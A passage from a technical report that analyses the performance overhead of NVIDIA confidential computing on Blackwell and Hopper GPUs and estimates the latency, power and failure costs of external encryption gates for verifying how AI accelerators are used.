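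The processor's encryption speed explains only part of the slowdown. Confidential.ai found that one processor core does the encryption for each GPU, and that this core could encrypt 13.9 GB/s if it did nothing else. Adding threads didn't help, and with sixteen of them the speed of transfers to the GPU fell to 5.4 GB/s. Yin and Wang got more bandwidth by opening more CUDA contexts, which are separate workspaces for programs on the same GPU. With several processes, each with its own context, bandwidth on a B300 recovered to 34 GB/s. In their tests, switching off the processor's AES instructions cut two-way bandwidth from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, but disabling only the widest versions cut it by just 3.4%. They conclude that the transfer channels and the setup of each copy limit bandwidth.

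Software that copies data in the usual way can slow down sharply. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, into a confidential GPU. A loader that spread the work over eight contexts, opened in advance, took 8.4 seconds. Confidential computing can also reverse the standard advice to use "pinned" memory, which the host locks in place so that a GPU can read it quickly, by making it slower than ordinary memory. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that pinned transfers on Tinfoil's B300s fell from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s, while transfers from ordinary memory fell only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s.

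None of these studies measured training across several servers, where the staging buffers could slow training the most. According to Confidential.ai, confidential mode blocks network cards from reading and writing GPU memory directly, so data for another server must first pass through the host. At 10 GB/s per GPU, that path could supply only a fifth of what a 400 Gb/s network card can send.

PCIe's encryption, IDE, would avoid the staging buffers if a protocol called TDISP were first used to add the GPU to the virtual machine's protected area. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this to be faster because it eliminates the copying, but the host processor, firmware and drivers must all support it. No published test appears to use it on these GPUs. Such a test would indicate a gate's overhead better than existing measurements do, because dedicated circuits on the link would do the encryption.

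### Encrypted commands

Confidential mode also encrypts the commands that the host sends to the GPU. A GPU program consists of many small functions called kernels, and the host submits each one with a command. Confidential.ai found that submitting one kernel took 3.45 µs normally and 15.7 µs in confidential mode. Waiting for the GPU to finish took no longer in confidential mode.

On Blackwell, the overhead roughly doubles when the virtual machine has several GPUs instead of one. Confidential.ai measured about 31 µs per submission with eight B200s. Verma and Drean also found that the overhead doubled on Blackwell, but on Hopper it stayed about the same. On their B300s, confidential mode raised kernel launch time from 7.4 to 26 µs. Most of the added time came from setup before the encryption, and they could not explain why the overhead was higher with several GPUs.

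Fortunately, software can submit many kernels at once. A CUDA graph is a recording of a fixed sequence of kernels, which the GPU can replay after a single command. Confidential.ai wrote a test program that imitates one step of text generation with about 181 kernels:

| How the program submits its kernels | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 times |
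| As one CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 times |

The graph removes nearly all of the loss, which is strong evidence that the number of commands matters far more than the computation. Confidential.ai attributes the slowdown to about 12 µs per submission, but 181 submissions at that rate account for only 2.2 ms of the 3.7 ms that confidential mode added.

Yin and Wang profiled a 27-billion-parameter model that lost 26% of its throughput and traced almost all of the loss to 1,138 small copies, each of which took 1,389 µs instead of 32 µs. They disagree that launches are the main problem. In their tests, submitting kernels one at a time slowed both modes equally.

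The two findings may both be right, because the tests differed in how busy the GPU was. In Confidential.ai's program, the GPU spends about 15 µs on each kernel, so a submission that takes longer than that leaves it idle. Yin and Wang generated text for 128 users at once, and each step took 21.5 ms. If that step also had around 180 submissions, the GPU had more than 100 µs of work per submission, and the host could easily submit more work before the GPU ran out.

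### Copies that hold up the scheduler

After each step of text generation, the GPU sends the chosen tokens back to the host. These transfers are tiny, and the host normally prepares the next step without waiting for them to finish. In confidential mode, the host has to wait until the copy has gone through the staging buffer, and the GPU runs out of work in the meantime.

This small delay explains some of the largest losses. Confidential.ai measured a loss of 34 to 39% for an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200 with SGLang, a popular program for serving models. NVIDIA's patch moves the waiting to a separate thread so the scheduler can continue. With that patch and others, the loss for a 72-billion-parameter model was almost zero in most tests and 6.5% in the worst. These two results come from different models, but when Confidential.ai applied the patches, the time per token on a single GPU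 also fell from 8.68 ms to its normal 5.63 ms.

Yin and Wang found a simpler remedy for vLLM, another serving program. By default, vLLM is designed to overlap the copies for one step with preparation for the next. In confidential mode, the copies run one after another anyway, so this feature only adds work. Turning it off raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, closing 57% of the gap to the 4,522 measured in normal mode. In a test that restored saved data from host memory, it also cut the delay before the first token from 935 to 413 ms, compared with 405 ms in normal mode.

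With 512 users, a separate-thread patch closed about half of the gap, raising throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in normal mode. The claim in the paper's abstract that the patch recovers up to 92% of the gap is therefore overstated, though the patched version did reach 92% of normal throughput.

| GPUs and model | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, Qwen3-8B (Confidential.ai) | Standard SGLang | 34–39% |
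| One B200, Qwen2.5-72B (Confidential.ai) | Patched SGLang | 0–6.5% |
| B300, several models (Yin and Wang) | vLLM | 1–28% |
| Eight B300s, Kimi K2.6 (Verma and Drean) | vLLM | 30–57% |
| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (Confidential.ai) | Patched SGLang | 0–14%, typically 3% |

NVIDIA's own results are among the most favourable. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* tested Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server with patched SGLang and advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Across the fourteen settings, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average loss of 3.9%, and only two settings reached 98%.

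The worst results in the table come from serving one or a few users at a time, when each step has little computation to hide the fixed delays. Speculative decoding, in which a model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them, makes this worse because it needs more exchanges with the host. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from around 21–26% to as much as 70%.

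### What happens on NVLink

Hopper gives a useful comparison because its NVLink traffic stays in plaintext. If encrypting the wire were expensive, Blackwell should lose much more. Verma and Drean found only a small difference:

| Effect of confidential mode on NVLink | Blackwell (encrypted) | Hopper (plaintext) |
|---|---|---|
| Time added to each exchange of up to 1 MB | 10–15 µs | 9–13 µs |
| Bandwidth kept in large transfers | 89% | 94% |

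The cipher is too fast to cause a delay of 10 µs or more, since a hardware engine takes something like 10 ns, a thousand times less. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to work that the GPU's secure firmware does for each operation between GPUs. They inferred the details, but the Hopper result rules out wire encryption as the main cause.

Encryption may explain part of the lost bandwidth. Blackwell kept about 5% less than Hopper, which is close to the 5.6% that tags would take up if every full NVLink packet carried one. The match could be a coincidence, because NVIDIA hasn't published its packet format and the two generations differ in other ways.

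Confidential.ai's measurements on four B200s are broadly consistent. The time for a small write from one GPU to another rose from 3.7 to 14.5 µs. Bandwidth fell by 11 to 12% when the GPU's dedicated copy engines moved the data and by 18% when its ordinary processing units did. All-reduce speed fell from 185 to 156 GB/s and all-to-all speed from 149 to 130 GB/s. The paper reports a 10% loss for both, but these speeds imply losses of 16% and 13%.

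Yin and Wang also measured 510 GB/s between two confidential B300s, about 45 times the speed of a single context's transfers from the host. They had no result for the same test in normal mode, so the overhead can't be calculated from this test. Hardware encryption clearly works on a fast link, and the slow part of confidential mode is the software path over PCIe.

The effect on a real workload depends on how much it communicates. When Confidential.ai split MiniMax-M2.7 over eight GPUs with tensor parallelism, the typical loss was about 3%. With four GPUs, the loss was 1.5%, and throughput was 94% of what eight delivered. Input length also matters. In one comparison, a model that used tensor parallelism lost 9.0% with inputs of 4,000 tokens and 14.5% with 32,000, because longer inputs meant larger all-reduces. For a different model, which didn't use tensor parallelism for its attention layers,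 the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as inputs got longer.

### Losing in-switch reduction

On Blackwell, NVIDIA treats the NVLink switch as outside the trusted area and gives it no keys, so confidential mode disables in-switch reduction. It also disables multicast, in which a GPU sends data once and the switch copies it to each recipient. In principle a switch could copy encrypted data without reading it, but all the recipients would need the same key and matching counters. Hopper keeps both functions because its switches are inside the trusted area and its traffic isn't encrypted.

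Losing multicast matters most for small messages. NVIDIA says that an all-reduce with multicast takes two steps however many GPUs take part, while a ring of eight GPUs takes fourteen. It says multicast is nearly three times as fast, and *Demystifying NVSHMEM* measured a similar speedup for a small all-reduce. When messages are small, a one-shot all-reduce over direct connections can recover much of this speed. Verma and Drean point out that expert parallelism loses little, because the switch has nothing to add up in an all-to-all.

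Software can lose other optimizations along with the switch functions. Some programs combine an all-reduce and the next calculation in one kernel. If that kernel uses multicast for even a small part of its work, it may not run when multicast is unavailable, and the program then falls back to slower, separate operations. NVIDIA patched SGLang so that one such kernel could use ordinary shared memory instead of multicast.

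Losing multicast is often reported to cause a 61% regression. The figure appears in gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, an AI-generated article that attributes it to a GitHub ticket by Verda, a cloud provider that rents out confidential B200s and B300s. The article doesn't specify how many GPUs or users the test had, or whether the 61% refers to throughput or delay, so the figure is best read as a bug report about one software setup.

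Other tests of the same model, Qwen3.5-397B, found far smaller losses. NVIDIA measured losses of at most 7.5%, and Confidential.ai measured 1.9 to 11.1% on eight GPUs. Both used patched versions of SGLang, so the 61% loss may come from the scheduler waiting as well as from the missing multicast. These results suggest that patches can recover most of the lost speed, though they can't restore multicast, which is a hardware feature. gentic.news cites that limit in arguing that no patch can fix the regression.

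However, NVIDIA's comparison may slightly understate the overhead, because NVIDIA ran the normal-mode baseline without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which gives the program access to faster collectives. If the baseline didn't use in-switch reduction, the test couldn't measure the effect of losing it.

### Why does training slow down?

Confidential.ai puts the overhead of training at 10 to 13% and blames encrypted collectives. Verma and Drean found losses of 18 to 32% and think that wire encryption is not the main cause. Part of the disagreement is in the arithmetic, because Confidential.ai counts the added time per step and leaves its worst run out of the headline. The table converts everything to lost throughput:

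| Study | GPUs | Training job | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential.ai | Eight B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 12% |
| Confidential.ai | Eight B200s | The same model, 8-bit | 19% |
| Confidential.ai | Eight B200s | 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 10% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all parameters | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 30% |
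| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all parameters | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32% |

The H200 results are the best evidence against wire encryption as the cause of the slowdown. H200s are Hopper GPUs, so their NVLink traffic was in plaintext, yet they lost about as much performance as the B300s. The results for LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, also fit Verma and Drean's explanation. LoRA needs less computation per step, but the host still issues many of the same commands, so fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step.

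The comparison between generations is imperfect because Verma and Drean trained different models on the two systems and ran each job once per mode. Single runs can mislead. An early Confidential.ai test showed a 16% loss for a workload that really lost 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. The company then began restarting the machine between runs.

Confidential.ai bases its case on the finding that matrix multiplication and GPU memory run at normal speed. This rules out slower computation, but the slowdown could still come from encrypted collectives, slow commands or host copies. NVIDIA disables its detailed profiling tools in confidential mode, so the paper has no direct breakdown of a training step.

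Confidential.ai's own 8-bit run casts doubt on the explanation. Confidential mode added 1.85 seconds to a 16-bit step and 3.5 seconds to an 8-bit step. Confidential.ai says that switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't reduce the traffic between GPUs, and suggests that the same traffic takes up a larger share of a shorter step. But the 8-bit step was longer in normal mode, at 14.5 seconds compared with 13.95 seconds for the 16-bit step. Training with 8-bit numbers needs many extra small operations to rescale them, so a fixed delay per operation seems a better explanation for the difference.

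A rough calculation shows how much each cause might contribute to the 16-bit run. The paper reports 627 trillion operations per second, presumably per GPU, which implies about 284,000 tokens per step. Suppose the model has 50 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, which gives about the right number of parameters, and processes 4,096 tokens at a time. Each step then needs about 13,900 all-reduces of 67 MB. If NVLink runs at its full rate and nothing overlaps with computation, the added times are:

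| Possible cause | Added time per step |
|---|---|
| NVLink bandwidth 11–18% lower | 0.2–0.4 s |
| 10–15 µs more for each all-reduce | 0.1–0.2 s |
| Ring all-reduce in place of in-switch reduction | 0.8 s |
| Measured total | 1.85 s |

The lower bandwidth explains less than a quarter of the measured loss, even if encryption caused all of the drop. Losing in-switch reduction could be the largest cause, because a ring sends almost twice as much data. The three causes together account for 1.1 to 1.4 seconds. If the transfers reached only 70% of NVLink's full rate, which is realistic, the total would be 1.6 to 1.9 seconds, close to the measured loss. Slow commands could explain any remainder.

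This depends on whether the normal-mode run used in-switch reduction, which Confidential.ai doesn't state. NVIDIA says its communication library turns in-switch reduction on by default where the hardware supports it. If it was on, Confidential.ai is right that the loss comes mainly from collectives, but losing in-switch reduction would matter more than the encryption.

A few more runs could settle most of this. The communication library has a setting that turns off in-switch reduction, so an engineer could train the same model in normal mode with in-switch reduction, in normal mode without it, and in confidential mode. The gap between the two normal runs would be the slowdown from losing in-switch reduction, and any further slowdown would come from confidential mode. Training one model on both Hopper and Blackwell, with several runs on each, would show how much overhead wire encryption adds.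 To measure the overhead of submitting commands, the engineer could record more of the training step in CUDA graphs, which reduces the number of submissions without changing the traffic between GPUs.

The January 2025 study of data-parallel training on H100s found a much larger slowdown. Encrypting gradient transfers among four GPUs made a training step take 8 times as long on average, and up to 41.6 times as long. H100s have no circuits for encrypting NVLink, so the researchers had to emulate encrypted transfers. Their result therefore shows the overhead without dedicated hardware and is of little use for predicting the overhead on current GPUs. On Blackwell, the largest training slowdown in the table is about 1.4 times.

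### What an external processor would pay

An external gate would encrypt traffic on the link, so the GPU and its software would work as they do now. The host could still copy data directly to the GPU, network cards could still reach GPU memory, and commands would reach the gate in their normal form. This would avoid most of the overhead on PCIe and the firmware delay on NVLink.

| Cost of confidential mode | Would an external gate have it? |
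|---|---|
| Host transfers fall from 55 to 11 GB/s | No, if the gate encrypts at line rate |
| About 12 µs more per kernel submission | No, but each submission would take perhaps 0.1–0.3 µs longer |
| Host waits for small copies | No |
| 10–15 µs more per NVLink exchange | No, but each exchange would cross two gates, adding about 0.2 µs |
| NVLink bandwidth for tags | Yes, up to about 6% if the gate encrypts |
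| No in-switch reduction or multicast | Yes, if the switch can't decrypt |

The estimate for a submission assumes three PCIe crossings, each delayed 30 to 110 ns by a gate that reads headers. The first crossing notifies the GPU, the second carries the GPU's request for the commands and the third carries the reply.

A gate would add overheads that confidential mode doesn't have, the largest of which is power. A separate gate would draw about 100 W for each Blackwell GPU, whereas Confidential.ai found that its GPUs drew no more power with confidential mode on than off, and often less because they spent more time idle. A gate would also delay traffic that confidential mode handles at full speed. An operator that wanted confidential mode for its own customers would have to accept both sets of overheads.

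For training, whether the gates allow in-switch reduction would matter most. In the 41-billion-parameter example, gates with a 100 ns delay and a tag on every packet would lengthen a step by about 1% if the job already used ring all-reduces. If the gates also stopped the job from using in-switch reduction, the step would take up to 7% longer. In-switch reduction would still work with a gate that only inspects traffic, or with one that decrypts data before it enters a trusted switch.

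## What extra errors and failures would it bring?

Bit errors on the wire would be a minor problem, because fast links already repair or resend damaged data thousands of times a second, but broken gates would matter more. At an assumed rate of 200 failures per billion hours for each gate, a cluster with 100,000 gates would lose one about every 50 hours, and restarting the job after each failure would take up about 0.3% of the cluster's time in total. If gates were several times less reliable, their failures would slow training more than the delay they add to traffic. Losses could be larger still if the gates were in a sealed enclosure that nobody could open for repairs.

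### How fast links live with errors

Noise sometimes makes a receiver misread a voltage level. PCIe Gen5 allows one wrong bit in 10¹². A sixteen-lane link carries about half a trillion bits per second each way, so at that limit it would make about one error every two seconds. Gen6, whose voltage levels are closer together, allows one error in 10⁶ bits (Das Sharma, 2022, *PCIe® 6.0 Specification and Beyond*). This limit counts only the first wrong bit of each burst, because a receiver that uses earlier bits to interpret later ones can turn one mistake into several.

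For a Gen6 x16 link at this limit, the numbers in each direction are:

- Sixteen lanes at 64 Gb/s carry about 10¹² bits per second, which gives about 1 million errors per second.
- The link sends 500 million flits per second, so about one flit in 500 arrives damaged.
- At Das Sharma's rate of five resends per million flits, the link resends 2,500 flits per second. Error correction therefore repairs about 99.8% of the damaged flits.

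Each 256-byte flit has 6 bytes for error correction and 8 for a checksum. The correction bytes form three pairs, and each pair covers every third byte of the flit and can repair one wrong byte. A burst that damages three neighbouring bytes leaves each pair one byte to repair, so the receiver can repair all three. Das Sharma estimates that resending bad flits uses 0.05% of the bandwidth, even if the sender also repeats everything it sent after the bad flit.

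A 64-bit checksum misses about one in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ random errors. If each link carried 2,500 bad flits per second in each direction, a fleet of 100,000 links would accept a corrupted flit about once in 1,200 years.

NVIDIA has not published NVLink's raw error rate. A Blackwell GPU receives 7.2 Tb/s, so it would see about 7 million errors per second at PCIe Gen6's error-rate limit, and more than a billion at the rate of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴ that high-speed Ethernet tolerates.

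### What changes when a gate splits the link

A gate can reduce the number of errors, because each half of the channel loses less signal than the whole. If the noise follows a bell curve, a link with an error rate of one in a million has a margin of about 4.75 standard deviations. Making the signal 10% stronger cuts the error rate by a factor of about twelve, and doubling the signal cuts it to about one in 10²¹. Real links improve less, since interference from neighbouring wires doesn't shrink with the loss. A gate right beside the GPU also splits the channel unevenly, so the long copper run to the switch stays almost as noisy as before.

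The gate adds parts that can fail. A gate on a Blackwell GPU's NVLink has 72 lanes, each with a transmitter and a receiver. It also has connectors, voltage regulators, clocks and firmware. When the server starts, the links on both sides of the gate have to adjust to their wiring, and the GPU is unreachable if either side fails to do so.

A weak lane may slow a link down without breaking it. PCIe can fall back to fewer lanes or a lower speed, which keeps the job running but makes every other GPU wait for the one on the slow link. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) quotes a breakdown of failures in ByteDance's clusters in which reduced PCIe speed accounts for 6.6% and NVLink errors for 1.7%.

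The gate's own memory is a less obvious risk. A gate that ends one link and begins another checks the arriving data, stores it and computes a new checksum on the way out. If a bit flips after the check but before the new checksum is computed, the checksum covers the corrupted data and the next receiver accepts it.

Such silent corruption is hard to trace. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines. The investigations took several hours to multiple days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. To avoid adding to these cases, a gate would need error-correcting memory along its whole data path.

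### When an error reaches an encrypted stream

Encryption catches this kind of corruption if the authentication tag covers the data end to end and the gate has no keys, because the tag check then fails at the receiver. The link can't fix the error by resending the packet, because it has already accepted it.

On PCIe, a single failed tag or counter error ends the secure connection. Soni (2021), in *Verification of Integrity and Data Encryption(IDE) for PCIe Devices*, explains that the error moves the encrypted stream into an "insecure" state and invalidates its key. The two ends must then set up new keys. The CXL Consortium (2025) specifies the same change of state for CXL when protected traffic fails its integrity check.

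Noise on the wire would almost never cause this, because the checksum catches nearly all of it. Faulty buffers and firmware bugs are more likely causes, and so is a gate that loses or reorders a packet, so that the counters at the two ends no longer match. Resets have a similar effect. Slides published by Conference Concepts (2025) indicate that resetting a PCIe function puts its trusted interfaces into an error state.

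Intel's *TDX Connect Architecture Specification* (2025) describes how a server with confidential virtual machines recovers:

1. The host detaches the device from the virtual machine and disables the encrypted stream.
2. If the management session has also failed, the host and the device start a new one, which means exchanging certificates, keys and signed measurements of the device's firmware.
3. They install six new keys, one for each direction in each of three classes of traffic.
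4. The host attaches the device again. The virtual machine checks the device's identity and settings, accepts its memory mappings and lets it run.

Nobody appears to have published how long this takes. The messages go through a mailbox one at a time, so it probably takes milliseconds to a few seconds. A large training job would probably crash when the device detached, and restarting it would take minutes. Software may also be slow to detect the problem. Williams (2025), in a message to other Linux kernel developers, notes that a stream can become insecure at any time after it starts, and that this is reported to the kernel through a separate error report.

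For encrypted NVLink, NVIDIA has not published what happens after a failed tag.

### How often GPU clusters already fail

The best-known case is Meta's 54-day Llama 3 training run in 2024, which had 466 interruptions on up to 16,384 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to hardware. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for this run, but that interval counts all 466 interruptions. Unexpected hardware failures came about every four hours.

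The table converts this run and three newer data sets to a common rate. It assumes eight GPUs per server for the 32,000-GPU job. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) studied the University of Illinois cluster.

| Cluster | What the operators counted | Events per billion GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, H100 | All unexpected interruptions | 20,000 |
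| Meta, 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | All unexpected interruptions | 12,000 |
| The same | PCIe devices | 2,200 |
| The same | Faulty GPU computation | 890 |
| The same | Network switches and cables | 640 |
| University of Illinois, A100 (Cui and colleagues) | NVLink errors | 200,000 |
| The same | NVLink errors that made a job fail | 4,500 |
| University of Illinois, H100 (Cui and colleagues) | NVLink errors | None seen |
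| Lablup, B200 | NVLink errors | 7,500 |

NVLink error rates vary widely. Cui and colleagues logged 1,922 NVLink errors in 895 days on 448 A100s, and 42% of them affected more than one GPU. The cluster's engineers considered most of the errors harmless, but an error that hit a running job had a 54% chance of making it fail. NVIDIA says to reset the GPU or reboot the server after such an error. Two incidents took a server out of service for more than two hours.

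The same study found no NVLink errors on 608 H100s in 146 days, but that is only about 2.1 million GPU-hours, so the true rate could be as high as 1,400 errors per billion GPU-hours. Lablup traced five of 17 failures on 504 B200s in 55 days to NVLink, which made it the largest identified cause. Five failures is a small sample, and Lablup counted GPU faults using the driver's error codes, which record NVLink faults but miss PCIe links that have slowed down.

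### A fleet of 100,000 gates

Suppose each of 100,000 GPUs has one gate, and gates fail at 200 per billion hours. The fleet then has 100,000 × 200 ÷ 10⁹ = 0.02 failures per hour, or one every 50 hours (about 175 per year). A cluster of 504 GPUs would go almost 14 months between gate failures, so this is mainly a problem for the largest runs.

Training jobs normally stop completely when one GPU becomes unreachable. Salpekar and colleagues report that restarting a job on 98,000 GPUs takes about 10 minutes, even after much work to shorten it. Setting up communication between the GPUs accounts for about 200 seconds of that, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. They reduced the stall to 3 minutes by dividing the GPUs into replicas that each train on different data, so that a failure restarts only one replica.

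The job also loses whatever it computed since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a typical interval according to Wan and colleagues, the average loss is 15 minutes. The next table combines these times with four possible failure rates.

| Gate failures per billion hours | Time between failures | Time lost, 3 minutes each | Time lost, 10 minutes each | Time lost, 25 minutes each |
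|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 hours | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 780 | 13 hours | 0.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 7,500 | 80 minutes | 4% | 13% | 31% |
| 22,800 | 26 minutes | 11% | 38% | 95% |

The 780 comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which reports that 0.057% of the links between Alibaba's network cards and switches fail each month. The 22,800 corresponds to an average life of five years per link, which *MCCL* (2026) cites to show that the first failure in a 100,000-GPU cluster would come within half an hour. The two rates differ by a factor of about 30, although they are for the same kind of link. The 7,500 is Lablup's rate for NVLink errors and represents a gate that causes as many new failures as those links already had.

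For a small PCIe gate, 200 failures per billion hours is a reasonable guess, though retimer makers don't publish failure rates that would confirm it. An NVLink gate would be a large chip drawing about 100 W, and faulty computation alone caused 890 interruptions per billion GPU-hours in Meta's GPUs, so a rate between 200 and 1,000 seems more realistic. To keep the loss below 1% with 10-minute restarts, the rate would have to stay below 600. Using separate devices for NVLink and PCIe would double the number of gates and halve the failure rate allowed for each.

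Demonstrating such a low failure rate takes a large trial. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 200 failures per billion hours, a developer would need about 15 million device-hours with no failures, which is 10,000 gates running for two months. A trial of that length would not show how the gates wear after several years.

At 200, gates would hardly change how often the job stops. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs already fails every 18 minutes, or about 167 times for every gate failure. But those existing failures also reduce the time spent training, so any further loss takes a larger share of it. With 10-minute restarts, Meta's GPUs would spend only 44% of their time training, so losing another 0.3% of total time would reduce the training done by about 0.75%. With the replica scheme, they train 80% of the time and the reduction is about 0.1%.

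### Failing closed and blocking by mistake

A fail-closed gate is meant to block traffic when it develops a fault, just as it would for a violation, but the traffic may not stop. *EROICA* (2025) describes a training job in which NVLink had failed on three workers. Their traffic moved to PCIe, and the job continued more slowly. If a failed NVLink gate had the same effect, the GPU would keep communicating over a different link, so a designer who relies on failing closed has to gate that link too.

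Some uses don't need fail-closed gates. An inspector who only wants to know afterwards whether a developer kept to a limit could let a broken gate pass traffic and record the gap. A developer might then break gates on purpose, but the inspector would notice the extra failures. A fleet with an expected 175 failures a year should nearly always have between 135 and 215, so the developer would have to explain 2,000.

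Petrie and Aarne want false positives to be rare but don't give a number, though a rough limit can be estimated from the fleet calculation. In 50 hours, 100,000 gates on Blackwell GPUs could process about 6 × 10¹⁹ full-size packets in one direction. A rule that judges each packet would need an error rate below 2 in 10²⁰ to cause no more stoppages than broken hardware does. A fixed rule about addresses could meet that limit, but a statistical test that guesses what a packet contains could not. If each gate instead made one decision per day about a large sample of traffic, an error rate of one in 200,000 would be enough.

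The way a gate blocks traffic also affects how much time is lost. Wan and colleagues report that failures with a clear error message take around a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. A job that hangs may produce no message until the communication library times out after 30 or 60 minutes, and one such hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. A gate should therefore report a refusal immediately.

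Even a brief false block can require a restart. *Leto* (2026) notes that training processes can stay stuck after a link outage ends, although nothing is wrong with the hardware. It cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which doing so fixed 73%.

### Updates and repairs behind a seal

The 50-hour estimate assumes that gates fail independently, but failures caused by a firmware bug would not be independent. If one bad update stopped every gate for a day, the cluster would lose 0.27% of its year, almost as much as it would lose to random failures in a year. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, interruptions from PCIe devices rose from negligible to 18% of the total, partly because a firmware bug switched storage drives to read-only mode.

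The gates will need updates. CERT/CC, which publishes warnings about security flaws, lists three in the PCIe encryption standard itself. In one, a receiver may accept stale data after a key change because it hasn't fully cleared the old traffic.

Operators usually guard against a bad update by trying it on a few machines and reinstalling the old version if something breaks. But many secure devices refuse firmware older than what they already run, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a version with a known flaw. To undo an update, the supplier would have to sign the old code again under a new version number. If the gate is used under a treaty, several governments might have to approve the re-signed code while the cluster stands idle.

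Planned updates take very little time if all gates install them together. Four 10-minute restarts take up less than 0.01% of a year. Updating gates one by one during a run could stop the job repeatedly.

A sealed enclosure makes ordinary repairs much harder. If it holds eight GPUs, each with its own gate, and nobody may open it, the 175 gate failures per year would put 1,400 GPUs out of use each year, or 1.4% of the fleet. Over five years, each lost GPU would miss half of its working life on average, so the fleet would do about 3.5% less work, roughly ten times the loss from restarts.

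The GPUs inside the enclosure fail too. In the cluster Cui and colleagues studied, operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.4% and 0.8% per year. If one failed GPU meant retiring all eight in its enclosure, the fleet would shrink by another 3 to 7% per year. These rates are based on only six replacements, but they are high enough that someone has to be able to open the enclosure, perhaps with inspectors present to reseal it.

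To guarantee how accelerators will be used in future, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently if someone tampers with it. A false alarm would then destroy working hardware. If one enclosure in a thousand had a false alarm each year, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would lose about 100 a year. For checking past use, they think it is enough for the enclosure to show signs of tampering, and a false alarm then leads to an inspection.

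### Spare lanes, spare GPUs and early warnings

Designers could build a gate that loses only part of its capacity when something in it fails. If one of a Blackwell gate's eighteen pipelines failed, the gate could shut down that link and keep the other seventeen, losing 5.6% of the bandwidth. Whether a job could continue depends on NVIDIA's software, because each link in an NVL72 goes to a different switch. Spare lanes are harder to provide because the GPU has no spare lanes to connect to them. Splitting the gate into two chips would limit the damage when one fails, but would double the number of chips that could fail.

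Spare GPUs are the simplest remedy, and large clusters already have them. Lablup's cluster kept 3 of its 63 servers in reserve, and Cui and colleagues calculate that a large job needs about 5% spare capacity to be available 99.9% of the time. Gates would require few additional spares. If each gate failure put an eight-GPU server out of service for 30 days, about 14 servers would be out at any time, or 0.12% of the fleet.

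Spare machines help most when they are already running. Salpekar and colleagues found that requesting new machines after a failure took up to five minutes, and that keeping some on standby avoided most of the wait. With standby machines and frequent checkpoints, a three-month ByteDance job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training.

The gate could also help engineers find faults. Meta's diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, and mainly had difficulty distinguishing a faulty sender from a faulty receiver. A gate between them adds another possible source of faults, but error counters on its two sides would show which stretch of wire is causing errors. Astera Labs' *Aries PCIe® Smart Retimers* lists similar functions in products already on sale, including link history, signal-quality measurements for each lane and warnings when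 a link starts to deteriorate.

Such warnings would let an operator replace a gate between jobs, but they won't catch every failure. Lablup compared 751 measurements from before ten GPU failures and found none that gave reliable warning across the different types of failure. Monitoring also has to be installed on every machine. In the case *EROICA* describes, the machines with broken NVLink had recently joined the cluster, and their out-of-date monitoring software missed the fault.

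## Where could the processor sit to keep the overhead small?

The processor would add the least overhead in the network card. The card already receives, encrypts and sends everything that passes between the server and the cluster network, so security checks would add perhaps 3 W per GPU and a fraction of a microsecond of delay. But the data that GPUs exchange over NVLink never passes through the card. A trusted NVLink switch or a block on the GPU die could check that data using far less power than a separate relay, because neither has to receive and resend the signal an extra time. Only NVIDIA could build either one for its GPUs.

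| Placement | Data per Blackwell GPU, each way | Traffic it misses | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay on the host PCIe link | up to 128 GB/s | NVLink | Server maker |
| Network card | up to 100 GB/s | NVLink, most host traffic | Card maker |
| Relay on NVLink | 900 GB/s | PCIe, host | NVIDIA |
| Trusted NVLink switch | 900 GB/s | PCIe, host | NVIDIA |
| Block on the GPU die | 1,350 GB/s, plus PCIe | None | NVIDIA |

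### A relay on the host's PCIe link

In a conventional eight-GPU server, a PCIe relay is much easier to build than an NVLink relay, because one large FPGA can handle the PCIe data rate and a finished chip could replace a retimer.

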